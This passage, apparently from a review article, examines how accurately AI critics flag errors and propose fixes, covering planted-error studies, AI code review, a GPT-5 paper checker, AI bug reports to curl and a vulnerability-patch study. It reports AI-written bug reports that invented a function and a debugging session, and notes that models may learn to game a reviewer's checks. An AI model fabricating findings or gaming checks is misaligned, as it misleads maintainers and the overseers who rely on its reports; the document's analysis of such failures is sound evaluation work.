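|---|---|---|
| General instruction | 246 | 63 |
| Critic | 226 | 23 |
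| Critic trained on correct diagnoses | 420 | 18 |
| Correct instructions | 512 | 0 |

The critic's specific instructions repaired no more pictures than the general instruction did. Its advantage was that it left most of the correct pictures alone. Most of its value in this system therefore came from selecting which pictures to edit, and its diagnoses added little until the researchers trained it to make better ones.

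Even correct instructions left 812 of the 1,324 faulty pictures (61%) unrepaired, most often because the editor failed to add a missing object. A reviewer who confirms that an instruction is right therefore still has to check the edited picture. The detector may also overstate the number of repairs, since a human judge confirmed only 72 of 100 apparent repairs from the trained critic and the correct instructions. In another sample, the judge confirmed a smaller share of repairs for the trained critic than for the untrained one, so the benefit of training is probably smaller than the table shows.

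### Experts who noticed errors and kept their own ratings

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how well experts reject an AI critic's wrong advice. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's score from 1 to 5 for each quality, with its reasons, marked how far they agreed, and could change their own rating. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that differed by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to analyse.

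The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. This gives a d′ of about 1.1, close to the estimate for Eladawy's programmers. Like the programmers, the experts were inclined to accept. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

Noticing an error rarely led the experts to change their own rating. They revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues present this as a gap between detecting errors and acting on them. But keeping one's own rating is often the right response to a planted error. The experts had already rated the videos without help, so they had nothing to undo when they noticed that an AI score was wrong. Committing to a judgement first seems to have protected them, as it did people in Kunar's search experiment.

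But correct advice also had little influence. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage, and all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one admitted to not knowing enough to judge. The AI flagged the mistake, but an expert who kept their first rating would still be accepting it.

On scores that the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's advice. This is weak evidence that the advice helped, because no group rated the videos twice without AI, and the person who set the reference ratings had also read the AI's comments. When the researchers used only the experts' unaided ratings as the reference, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

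Raters who read the same critique may make the same mistakes. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a test in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only one paper and four people, the narrower spread could be chance. If a shared critique does make ratings more similar, agreement between raters is weaker evidence that they are right, and a developer who trains a model on those ratings could teach it the critic's mistakes. McAleese and colleagues raised the same concern about CriticGPT.

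### Code reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic

The leading AI companies now use critics in everyday programming. OpenAI trained its gpt-5-codex model to review code, and the reviewer checks every pull request (proposed code change) inside the company. CriticGPT saw only a question and a short answer, while the newer reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs. With these abilities, it catches more bugs and raises fewer false alarms, so they improved its ability to tell bugs from correct code and didn't just change how readily it reports them.

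OpenAI chose settings that put precision first, for much the same reason as Coverity. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. Neither figure measures how often programmers adopted the reviewer's remedy, since they may have responded to a comment with a quite different change from the one it proposed.

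Anthropic's Code Review uses several AI agents to look for bugs in parallel, then checks their findings to remove false ones. It posts each remaining finding on the relevant line with a severity level, and people decide whether to approve or block the change. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool. If those figures include the tool's own comments, the increase doesn't show that human reviewers became more thorough.

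Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* adds that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Like Google's "Not useful" rate, this figure leaves out wrong findings that engineers ignored. It also can't show whether engineers accepted findings with a wrong explanation or remedy. To find out, Anthropic could plant known bugs and vary the explanations and remedies its engineers see.

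None of these figures compares how many bugs human reviewers catch with and without the tools. Trębacz warns that developers may rely too much on the AI reviewer and that models may learn to game its checks. At OpenAI, the same Codex model writes and reviews code, so it may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make when writing code.

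## An AI checker of published research papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI research. It rates the system's suggested repairs separately from the rest of each critique, which the CriticGPT study didn't do. It also measures how many of the mistakes the system flagged were real and how many planted mistakes it caught, so its figures cover every step from detecting a mistake to proposing a correct remedy.

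### How the checker reads a paper

Software first converts the paper's PDF into text, and OpenAI's GPT-5 then works on it in stages:

1. It lists possible mistakes, each with a location and an explanation.
2. A second run checks each item and removes those it judges false. It marks the rest as "potentially substantive" if they could change the paper's results, alter how people interpret them, or confuse a typical reader.
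3. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sorts the mistakes by type.
4. GPT-5 proposes a fix for each mistake or answers "No immediate fix".

The checker looks only for objective mistakes, meaning those with a clear right or wrong answer, such as an incorrect formula, an invalid proof step, a number in the text that contradicts a table, or a reference to the wrong figure. Its instructions rule out comments on novelty, experimental design and writing quality. This makes the flags much easier to verify, because experts who disagree about whether an experiment was worth doing can usually agree on whether a derivative is correct.

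Bianchi and colleagues ran the checker on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR, for less than $0.50 per paper. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, just over half of them mathematical. It flagged something in 99.2% of the papers, so a flag is useful for locating a possible mistake but hardly at all for judging whether a paper is better or worse than others.

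### Precision and hit rate

To measure precision, the researchers randomly chose 60 papers in which the checker had marked at least one mistake as potentially substantive. They divided the papers among themselves and judged all 316 flags. They confirmed 263 as real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. The researchers had built the checker, which may have made them lenient. Nearly three quarters of all the papers had no substantive flag and were left out of the sample.

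To measure the hit rate, the researchers planted 90 mistakes across 15 altered copies of five of their own papers. The checker caught 60.0% of them on average over three runs. It did best on mathematical mistakes (66.7%) and worst on wrong cross-references (53.8%). If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes, and the checker would find about 3.9 of them.

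The checker was also fairly good at judging how serious a mistake was. The human judges called 86 of the 263 real mistakes substantive. The checker had marked 62 of those 86 as substantive, along with 14 of the 177 they considered minor, which gives a d′ of about 2.0. However, severity is partly a matter of opinion, and the judges sometimes disagreed about it.

### From 100 flags to 54 correct fixes

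The researchers assessed the remedies for 240 of the real mistakes. The checker proposed a fix for 207 and answered "No immediate fix" for the other 33. The judges considered 157 of the fixes correct, which is 75.8% of the fixes but only 65.4% of the mistakes. (The paper's abstract gives 75.8% as the share of mistakes.)

Combined with the checker's precision, these rates give the following results for 100 flags:

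| Outcome | Flags |
|---|---|
| Real mistake, correct fix | 54 |
| Real mistake, wrong or inadequate fix | 17 |
| Real mistake, "No immediate fix" | 11 |
| No mistake | 17 |

(The numbers add up to 99 because of rounding.)

An author who ignored every finding without a correct fix would leave 29 of the 83 real mistakes uncorrected. An author who applied every fix without checking it would make 54 good corrections and 17 bad ones, and would also change some correct passages that had been wrongly flagged. The study doesn't report how many false flags came with a fix. If the rate was the same as for real mistakes, about 14 did, and 63% of all the fixes would be correct.

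Checking first that each mistake is real would raise that share from 63% to 76%. In the example of the thousand files, the same check raised it from 7% to 30%. The gain is smaller here because most of the checker's flags already point to real mistakes. Most of the bad fixes are for real mistakes too, so the check doesn't remove them.

The checker's 76% fix rate is higher than that of many tools described so far, but its task was easier. It was told to give concrete corrections only for clearly safe changes, such as wrong references, mislabelled figures and obvious typos. It still proposed fixes for 86% of the real mistakes, and about a quarter of those fixes were wrong, so it should probably have declined more often. The study doesn't give a separate rate for substantive mistakes, which may be harder to fix.

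### A fix that the reviewer accepted

One of the paper's examples of a correct fix comes from an ICLR 2024 paper that needed a way to measure the size of a matrix. Its authors took the difference between each pair of columns, measured it with an existing norm G, and added up the results:

‖M‖ = Σ G(Mⱼ − Mₖ), over all pairs of columns j < k.

A norm is a measure of size that obeys three rules: only zero has size zero, multiplying something by a number μ multiplies its size by the absolute value |μ|, and the size of a sum is never greater than the sum of the sizes. The proof of the paper's Theorem 1 used two incorrect equations, ‖μM‖ = μ‖M‖ and G(a + b) = G(a) + G(b).

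The checker found both, in two numbered equations in the appendix. The first fails when μ is −1, because it would make the size negative. The second fails if, for example, G is the absolute value, a is 1 and b is −1, since the left side is then 0 and the right side is 2. The checker proposed replacing μ with |μ| in the first equation and "=" with "≤" in the second, and said the equations needed no other changes. The human reviewer agreed and concluded that the proof was now correct.

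Both changes are right, but the definition seems to break the first rule. If all the columns of a matrix are the same, every difference between them is zero, so the matrix has size zero even if it is full of ones. This problem appears in neither the checker's analysis nor the reviewer's remarks. Bianchi and colleagues paraphrased the passage, so the original paper may exclude such matrices or deal with them elsewhere. If it doesn't, an expert approved a corrected proof that still fails to show that this measure is a norm.

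In another case, the problem was more serious than the checker's explanation suggested. The checker objected to one step in a proof that an AI model always gives different graphs (networks of nodes) different numerical representations. The reviewer followed this up and constructed two different graphs with the same representation, which showed that the theorem was false and the proof could not be repaired.

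### "No immediate fix" and misread formulas

The checker typically answered "No immediate fix" when a contradiction was hard to resolve or a correction would mean rewriting much of the paper. Bianchi and colleagues therefore suggest that this answer can itself signal a serious problem. This is plausible, but they don't report how many of the 33 mistakes were substantive. Minor problems can also lack an immediate fix. In one paper, the text gave 500 optimisation steps but a table gave 1,000, and only the authors know which number is right.

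The false flags typically came from unusual notation or errors in converting the PDF to text. One paper correctly stated that an error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. The conversion dropped the square root, and the checker flagged the resulting 1/n as a mistake. The researchers found such cases fairly easy to recognise from the checker's reasoning. A reader who sees an objection to 1/n can check the page and find 1/√n. If the checker had only marked the formula, the reader might have checked the mathematics instead.

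Flags caused by unusual notation probably take longer to rule out. One paper used the letter Z for a list of probabilities, and the checker treated Z as something else, perhaps because other papers use the letter differently. To dismiss that flag, a reader has to find where the paper defines Z.

### Tests that score the explanation too

The judges in this study accepted or rejected each flag as a whole, so the checker's precision doesn't show how often it marked the right place for the wrong reason. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a test containing 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that led to a correction or retraction. Its scoring is stricter, and a model scores a hit only if it gives the right location and describes the same error. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a hit rate of 21.1% and a precision of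 6.1%.

Some of the gap between 6.1% and 83.2% comes from the scoring. SPOT counts every flag that doesn't match a known error as false, and it has only about 1.1 known errors per paper. A system that raised 4.7 flags per paper couldn't score above about 24%, even if every flag were right. Son and colleagues think few of the unmatched flags were real errors, and experts who examined some of the output found misunderstandings typical of students. But authors rarely publish corrections for small errors, so SPOT's list is probably incomplete.

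Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had a more complete list of errors, because mathematicians had refereed each of their 16 AI-written proofs. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the 24 errors with a precision of 76%, even though its explanations had to match the referees'. These rates are close to those of Bianchi and colleagues, although the sample is tiny.

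Neither test shows how often a model is right that an error exists but wrong about the details. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored the two separately in *AdvancedMathBench*, using 888 AI-written proofs that experts had annotated. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When the location and reasons it gave also had to match the experts', the figure fell to 55.1%. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete grounds.

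Their results also show that a difference in threshold can look like a difference in ability. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 21.1% of the valid proofs, nearly always over something trivial. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly rejected only 3.6%, but it caught just 37.9% of the invalid ones. The two models were about equally good at telling valid proofs from invalid ones, with a d′ of about 1.4 for GPT-5.5 and 1.5 for Claude, but GPT-5.5 did much better on the benchmark's combined score for these verdicts, at 76.0 against 54.4.

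Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) also tested remedies in *PRISMM-Bench*. They collected 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers had noticed, such as a figure that contradicts the text. Models had to identify the inconsistency from four options and, in a separate question, choose how to resolve it. The table shows the results for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort.

| What GPT-5 saw | Identified the inconsistency | Chose the right remedy |
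|---|---|---|
| Only the conflicting parts | 63.8% | 54.4% |
| The whole paper | 46.9% | 41.1% |

Guessing would score 25%. GPT-5 did better on both questions when given only the relevant parts, but it still chose the wrong remedy almost half the time. The checker's 76% is higher partly because it proposed fixes only for mistakes it had found itself, which were probably the ones it could analyze best.

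### How much depends on the model's date

The SPOT results, from May 2025, are already out of date. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single attempt. Google's tool, which divides a paper into segments and uses more computing power on the difficult ones, found 89.7%.

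Jayaram and colleagues compare these figures with o3's 21.1%, but the comparison overstates the progress. The 21.1% covers all of SPOT, including duplicated images, none of which o3 found. On equations and proofs alone, o3 found 62.6% when it had four attempts. They also used a more lenient grader and don't report precision.

Their survey of authors who tried an earlier version of the tool suggests that many of its comments were wrong. Over 90% of respondents found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at another thought it was mostly or entirely factual. Authors know their papers well, so they can probably discard a wrong comment quickly.

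Results also depend on the kind of error. GPT-5 caught 60% of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues planted. *FLAWS* (2025) planted 713 errors that undermined papers' key claims, and GPT-5 found only 39.1% of them, even with ten guesses per paper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. Litvak didn't count false flags, so it isn't clear how much extra checking the combined list would require.

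Recent models can be very precise when they flag errors that a reader can prove. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and all five were real, including one in a paper Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote. Five flags are too few to establish a rate, since a tool with a precision of 70% would be right on all five about one time in six.

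An audit of astrophysics papers with Claude Opus 5.5 went less well. It reported 872 "major errors", and for *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few. The first concerned a paper that described its simulations as matching observations. Torrey thought the description was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, so it wasn't an error. The audit's proposed correction was barely readable and put too much weight on a single calibration that astrophysicists generally avoid. The checker's rules would have excluded this flag, because whether a simulation matches observations well enough is a matter of judgement.

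## AI bug reports sent to curl and other open-source projects

Unlike astrophysicists, who can ignore a doubtful audit of their papers, people who maintain widely used software can't safely ignore a report of a security hole, because attackers may exploit the hole if it is real. Many maintainers work in small teams or in their spare time on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Strangers with AI tools now send them far more reports than before.

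The fullest record of AI bug reports comes from curl, a program and code library for transferring files over the internet. It has about 176,000 lines of code and runs on billions of phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, has described the reports in blog posts, talks and weekly emails. Most of the numbers are his, and they are based on the maintainers' own verdicts on each report.

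### Invented bugs with confident fixes

For several years curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker can use to do harm). In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg counts 415 reports up to about the end of 2023. Of these, 64 described real vulnerabilities, and most of another 77 described ordinary bugs. The other two thirds were worthless, but the maintainers could usually recognize them quickly.

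A report that arrived on December 28, 2023, was harder to dismiss. It described a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than fits in the memory set aside for it, which may let an attacker take control. The report was detailed and in good English, and its sender had a decent record on HackerOne, the platform curl used for reports. It also proposed a fix, which made Stenberg think the sender understood the problem.

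Within 19 minutes Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow, so he asked exactly where it happened. The replies, which also looked AI-written, contained more inventions. He closed the report that afternoon because there was no overflow. According to a reader's comment under the post, the AI had picked out a call to "strcpy", a function that copies text without checking its length and often causes overflows, but the surrounding code already checked the length. If so, the AI had picked a reasonable place to look but invented the fault, and its proposed fix made that fault more believable.

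Such reports became more common. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimates that about 20% of submissions so far that year were AI "slop" and that only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. One report from this period named a function that doesn't exist and included a made-up debugging session for a crash that never happened. Seven maintainers shared the work of assessing reports. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), each report took them from hours to several days and usually needed more than one person. In slides from February 2026, Stenberg put the share of slop at 30% to 70% but said the exact rate was hard to assess. The project closed its bug bounty on February 1.

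### Joshua Rogers's list

By then Stenberg had also seen AI tools do much better. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a keynote in which Stenberg discussed both the flood of bad reports and the flaws that only AI tools had found.

Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, found many of those flaws using AI-assisted analysers, mainly one called ZeroPath. In September 2025 Rogers reported a security flaw in curl's support for logging in to file servers with Kerberos, an authentication system. The flaw was real, but that code was also broken in another way, so no attacker could reach it. Rogers had found the right place, but the best remedy was to delete the code, and the maintainers removed the whole feature.

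Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 possible problems. curl's maintainers were already running several conventional analysers, including Coverity's, and fixing everything they reported. Even so, the list led to about 50 fixes, according to Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers*. The rest included some false positives, but also many items that the maintainers thought too minor to change or didn't quite agree with. So, as with Google's "effective false positives", the share that led to a fix (about 25%) is lower than the share that was true. Rogers soon sent two more lists, of 47 and 158 possible problems.

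One finding concerned a function whose comment listed an argument as optional. The code always wrote to that argument, so the analyser reported that curl would crash if a caller left it out. The comment and the code did contradict each other, but the argument was never optional, so the maintainers corrected the comment. A programmer who trusted the diagnosis would probably have added a pointless check to working code.

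Other findings needed less rework. One was a memory leak that had been in the code for over a decade. A function returned early when a security message had the wrong length, so it skipped a later line that freed some memory. Once someone has seen the leak, fixing it takes almost no thought. Another finding was that curl accepted packets from any address during a transfer with TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol. The proposed remedy, accepting packets only from the server that answered first, was correct.

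Stenberg chose these examples to show how clever the tool was, so they are probably better than average. Overall, he describes the tool modestly, as one that "highlights code areas that need more attention". He has since written that AI tools can often supply a patch too, though usually not a complete fix.

### Real bugs, wrongly called vulnerabilities

curl briefly took reports through GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, then returned to HackerOne in March 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reports that slop was no longer a problem, that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and that 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities. By October, he writes in *ignore the slop* (2026), every report of the previous few months had involved AI.

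It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better AI and how much from ending the bounty, which had attracted people looking for quick money. More than 20 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were also getting more and better reports. But *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) covers a Linux Foundation survey in which large projects were the worst affected by slop and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern.

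The largest batch with published verdicts came from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, which scans enrolled open-source projects for vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a November 5 email listing 45 vulnerabilities. The table compares this batch with curl's other reports.

| Reports to curl | Vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty, to about the end of 2023 (415) | 15% | 19% | 66% |
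| All reports in 2026 | about 15% | about 43% | about 42% |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 (45) | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The middle row is approximate, because its 15% dates from April and its 43% is an average over more of the year.

The share of reports that describe a real vulnerability has hardly changed since before most reporters used AI, but the other reports have changed. Most of them used to describe no real bug, whereas 36 of OSS-Scanner's 40 mistaken claims did describe one. OSS-Scanner gave the right location in 41 of 45 claims and the right diagnosis in five.

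Calling an ordinary bug a vulnerability is a misdiagnosis, and reviewers often can't detect it from the code alone. They also need to know whether an attacker can trigger the bug, whether the documentation already warns about the behaviour, and whether any real program uses curl in that way. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg complains about findings that rely on option combinations nobody is likely to use. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already described.

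These mistakes nearly always overstate the problem. Stenberg says it is basically unheard of for a researcher to understate one. This suggests that reporters set a low bar for calling a bug a vulnerability, which their incentives would explain. They lose little by wrongly reporting a vulnerability, because the maintainers do the checking, but if they mistake a real vulnerability for an ordinary bug, they give up the credit for a published vulnerability. Neil (2026), who maintains another open-source project, suspects that some people send AI-generated reports mainly for that credit.

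But part of the disagreement is about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. OSS-Scanner rated 44 of its 45 findings as low severity, and curl had just raised its bar for that category, partly to cope with the number of reports. Under the older standard, more than five of the 45 would probably have qualified.

The mislabelled bugs still take up the project's time, because work on vulnerabilities takes priority over nearly everything else. For each confirmed vulnerability, the maintainers also have to work out when the bug first appeared and write a public advisory. In *Daniel's week* of September 25, 2026, Stenberg describes a batch of reports that was much easier to handle. The security company Aisle sent 160 problems it had found with AI and already classified as ordinary bugs, many with patches. Most were genuine, and the maintainers fixed the ones they wanted to, in whatever order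 they liked.

Despite the 11%, curl could not safely ignore OSS-Scanner. In September an Anthropic researcher had used the same tool to find a flaw in how curl uploads files over HTTP/2, a common web protocol. Under rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine. Stenberg calls it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time, and the team brought its next release forward by two weeks. By mid-November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. It had published more vulnerabilities in the first half of the year than in the previous three years combined.

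### Why better reports take longer to judge

The 2023 WebSocket report took most of a day to assess because it looked competent. The newer reports are mostly competent, which is why they also take time. They tend to describe what curl really does, and they often include a script that reproduces it. Running the script shows that the behaviour occurs, but not whether it endangers anyone. The maintainers have to judge that from their knowledge of the documentation and of how other programs use curl.

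Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each issue takes hours to days and that higher-quality reports take longer. Once the team has confirmed a problem, fixing it is usually quick. The reports are also slow to read because many are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines. Several people may report the same bug because they use the same tools.

However, the team confirmed the HTTP/2 flaw within hours, and Stenberg called that report awesome, so report quality alone can't be what slows the work. Reviewers can easily judge a clear, serious flaw with a good report, or an obvious invention. Cases close to the line between a bug and a vulnerability take longer, and AI has greatly increased their number.

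Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that many people who send AI bug reports now lack the knowledge to answer maintainers' follow-up questions (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). He estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and said some were now getting hundreds at once. Cloudflare's security chief, Grant Bourzikas, told CyberScoop that AI bug reports are full of speculation about whether anyone could exploit the bug, which leaves people to find out.

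Stenberg's slides quote a calculation by the company Contrast Security that compares the cost of an AI scan with the cost of reviewing its findings. The scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of fixing any bugs.

curl's maintainers have tried several ways to cope. They stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026, which Stenberg thinks may have been the project's best decision in a long while. In October, reports arrived at about ten a day for a time, according to *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026. The team then moved all reports of low or medium severity to its public issue tracker, so that outsiders could help to judge them. As Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*, each report there starts with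 a label meaning that nobody has yet decided whether it is a vulnerability. The maintainers replace this with a severity level or with "NONE", and in the second case they treat the report as an ordinary bug. In effect, they accept the location and throw out the diagnosis.

### Patch the Planet and MDASH

Another approach is to have experts check the AI's findings before maintainers see them. The security firm Trail of Bits does this in an initiative called Patch the Planet, which covers 70 codebases. Its public tally in October 2026 was as follows:

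| Status | Reports |
|---|---|
| Reported and confirmed | 1,357 |
| Fix submitted, awaiting a decision | 213 |
| Fix merged | 466 |
| All potential bugs reported | 2,036 |

The first three numbers add up to exactly 2,036, so they seem to be separate stages, with 1,357 reports that have no submitted fix yet. If so, 1,357 isn't the number of confirmed bugs, and dividing it by 2,036 doesn't give a precision of two thirds. The total also includes reports that someone closed after a first look. So far, 23% of the reports have led to a merged fix and another 10% have a fix waiting, but the tally doesn't show how many of the rest are real.

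The number of distinct bugs may also be smaller than the tally. In four of the entries for Scapy, a tool for analysing network traffic, traffic from a PostgreSQL database makes it stop capturing. These look like the same fault or closely related ones, yet one is rated high severity and three medium, so even experts' checks apparently don't make severity ratings consistent.

A Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on curl in June, in cooperation with OpenAI and probably as part of the same initiative. *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026 reports 22 issues, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. The others were ordinary bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. Stenberg doesn't say how many of the 22 the engineer had called vulnerabilities, so these figures don't give an error rate.

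GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, filtered much harder in a pilot with the codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, say that it turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six projects. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, no more than one finding in 20 became a report. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the steps:

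1. A Microsoft security model scanned the code.
2. GitHub's security team removed duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a specific fix. This took about two days per project.
4. The maintainers received the result as a private report.

By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release. The share fixed, 56%, is much higher than Patch the Planet's 23%, but the two are only loosely comparable. The MDASH projects, which include the image editor ImageMagick and the networking library Netty, had all received money from a GitHub security fund, and nobody has published how long each report in either scheme had been waiting.

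A fix rate also depends on how much time the maintainers have. curl has people who work on it full time, which many projects don't. Within two weeks, it had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems OSS-Scanner found (73%), although no outside expert seems to have prepared those reports as MDASH's researchers did.

### Do maintainers need fixes?

The title of Wolf and Cochran's post states GitHub's argument. A Netty maintainer in the pilot agrees, saying that finding vulnerabilities is no longer the bottleneck and that the hard part is fixing them in the little time maintainers have. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before work on a fix could start, and that the pilot's reports made this much more efficient.

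Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026 that very few people who report a vulnerability contribute a fix or help with one. He asks reporters to include a patch even if it is imperfect, because a patch that gets 80% of the way is still valuable and helps the curl team understand the problem. This is a good reason not to hide every doubtful remedy from an expert, but it applies only if the expert knows the code well enough to finish the patch.

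If confirming a problem takes hours or days and the fix is usually quick, a proposed fix saves curl's maintainers the smaller part of the work. A proposed fix can also add work. In one of OSS-Scanner's findings, the AI objected to correct code and proposed a replacement that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. OSS-Scanner's better patches were sometimes almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the long report and write the fix.

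Unsolicited fixes have also become a burden. In autumn 2026, curl saw a steep rise in proposed code changes made with AI, and their quality was uneven. Stenberg suspects that some contributors didn't understand what their AI agent had produced. curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. Neil closed three proposed changes without comment because they improved nothing important.

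So the checking may have helped MDASH's maintainers more than the fixes did. Researchers had confirmed that the problem in each report was real, but the pilot didn't test verified reports without a fix, so its results can't show how much each helped. curl's experience with Aisle suggests that it also helps if the people who send fixes stay to discuss them. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in curl, and attributes this to accurate findings "backed up by a team of skilled humans". Rogers now works at Aisle, and by September only three people had written more of the year's changes to curl.

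## AI patches for known vulnerabilities

Once a project has confirmed a vulnerability, people know where the fault is and why it is dangerous, so the main uncertainty is how to fix it. In GitHub's pilot, Microsoft's researchers had worked out each fix by hand, so the results don't show how good patches are when an AI writes them alone. 1Password, a password manager company, tested such patches in a 2026 study called FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects").

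### Six complex vulnerabilities

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, chose six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including one in the Linux kernel known as "Copy Fail" and one in the Exim mail server. All six became public between March 26 and May 12, 2026, so the AI models had probably not seen the fixes in training. The researchers also picked hard cases, in which the project's own fix had changed several files, functions or paths through the code.

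ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the patches. For each vulnerability, the researchers prepared nine prompts that differed in style, completeness and accuracy. They combined each prompt with three ways of working: writing a patch in one go, revising it with the help of a validator, or exploring the code freely. With 20 attempts per combination, each model wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, for a total of 6,480 across both models and all vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the project's real fix.

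1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the other 6,080:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and did no other harm | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Some patches in the second row rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones. Others replaced a list of what the program allows with a list of what it forbids, which lets through anything not on the new list.

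Even many of the patches in the first two rows were fragile. One vulnerability was in Spring AI, a toolkit for adding AI to Java programs. It passed text from users to an evaluator that can run text as code. Both models often wrote patches that neutralised certain characters, which blocked the malicious input in the prompt but left the unsafe evaluator in place. An attacker might still reach it with different characters. A correct fix replaces it with a restricted evaluator that can't run dangerous code. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows had a weakness of this kind, so fewer than a third of all the patches fixed the vulnerability robustly.

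An attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, including automatic validation. The harder task is finding the one patch in four that is clean. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that being confident in a patch often requires understanding the code at least as well as someone who could write the fix. If so, AI patches for complex vulnerabilities save experts little time. But the study didn't measure how long checking or writing a patch takes, and a reviewer who has understood a vulnerability once can judge many patches for it.

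### Correct and incorrect guidance

In the study, 31% of the patches were clean when the prompt contained only verified information about the vulnerability and how to fix it, compared with 15% when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the direction of the fix. This is the study's most useful comparison for people who act on AI findings.

A wrong diagnosis can do harm even if nobody applies the remedy that came with it. A maintainer who passes an AI report to a coding agent without checking the explanation may halve the chance of a clean fix. But even with correct guidance, more than two thirds of the resulting patches had something wrong with them.

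The 26.0% figure also depends on how many prompts of each kind the researchers included. If every prompt belonged to one of these two groups, about three in ten of the patches came from prompts with wrong guidance. For a project that checks its diagnoses first, the 31% figure is more relevant.

### What the critics found

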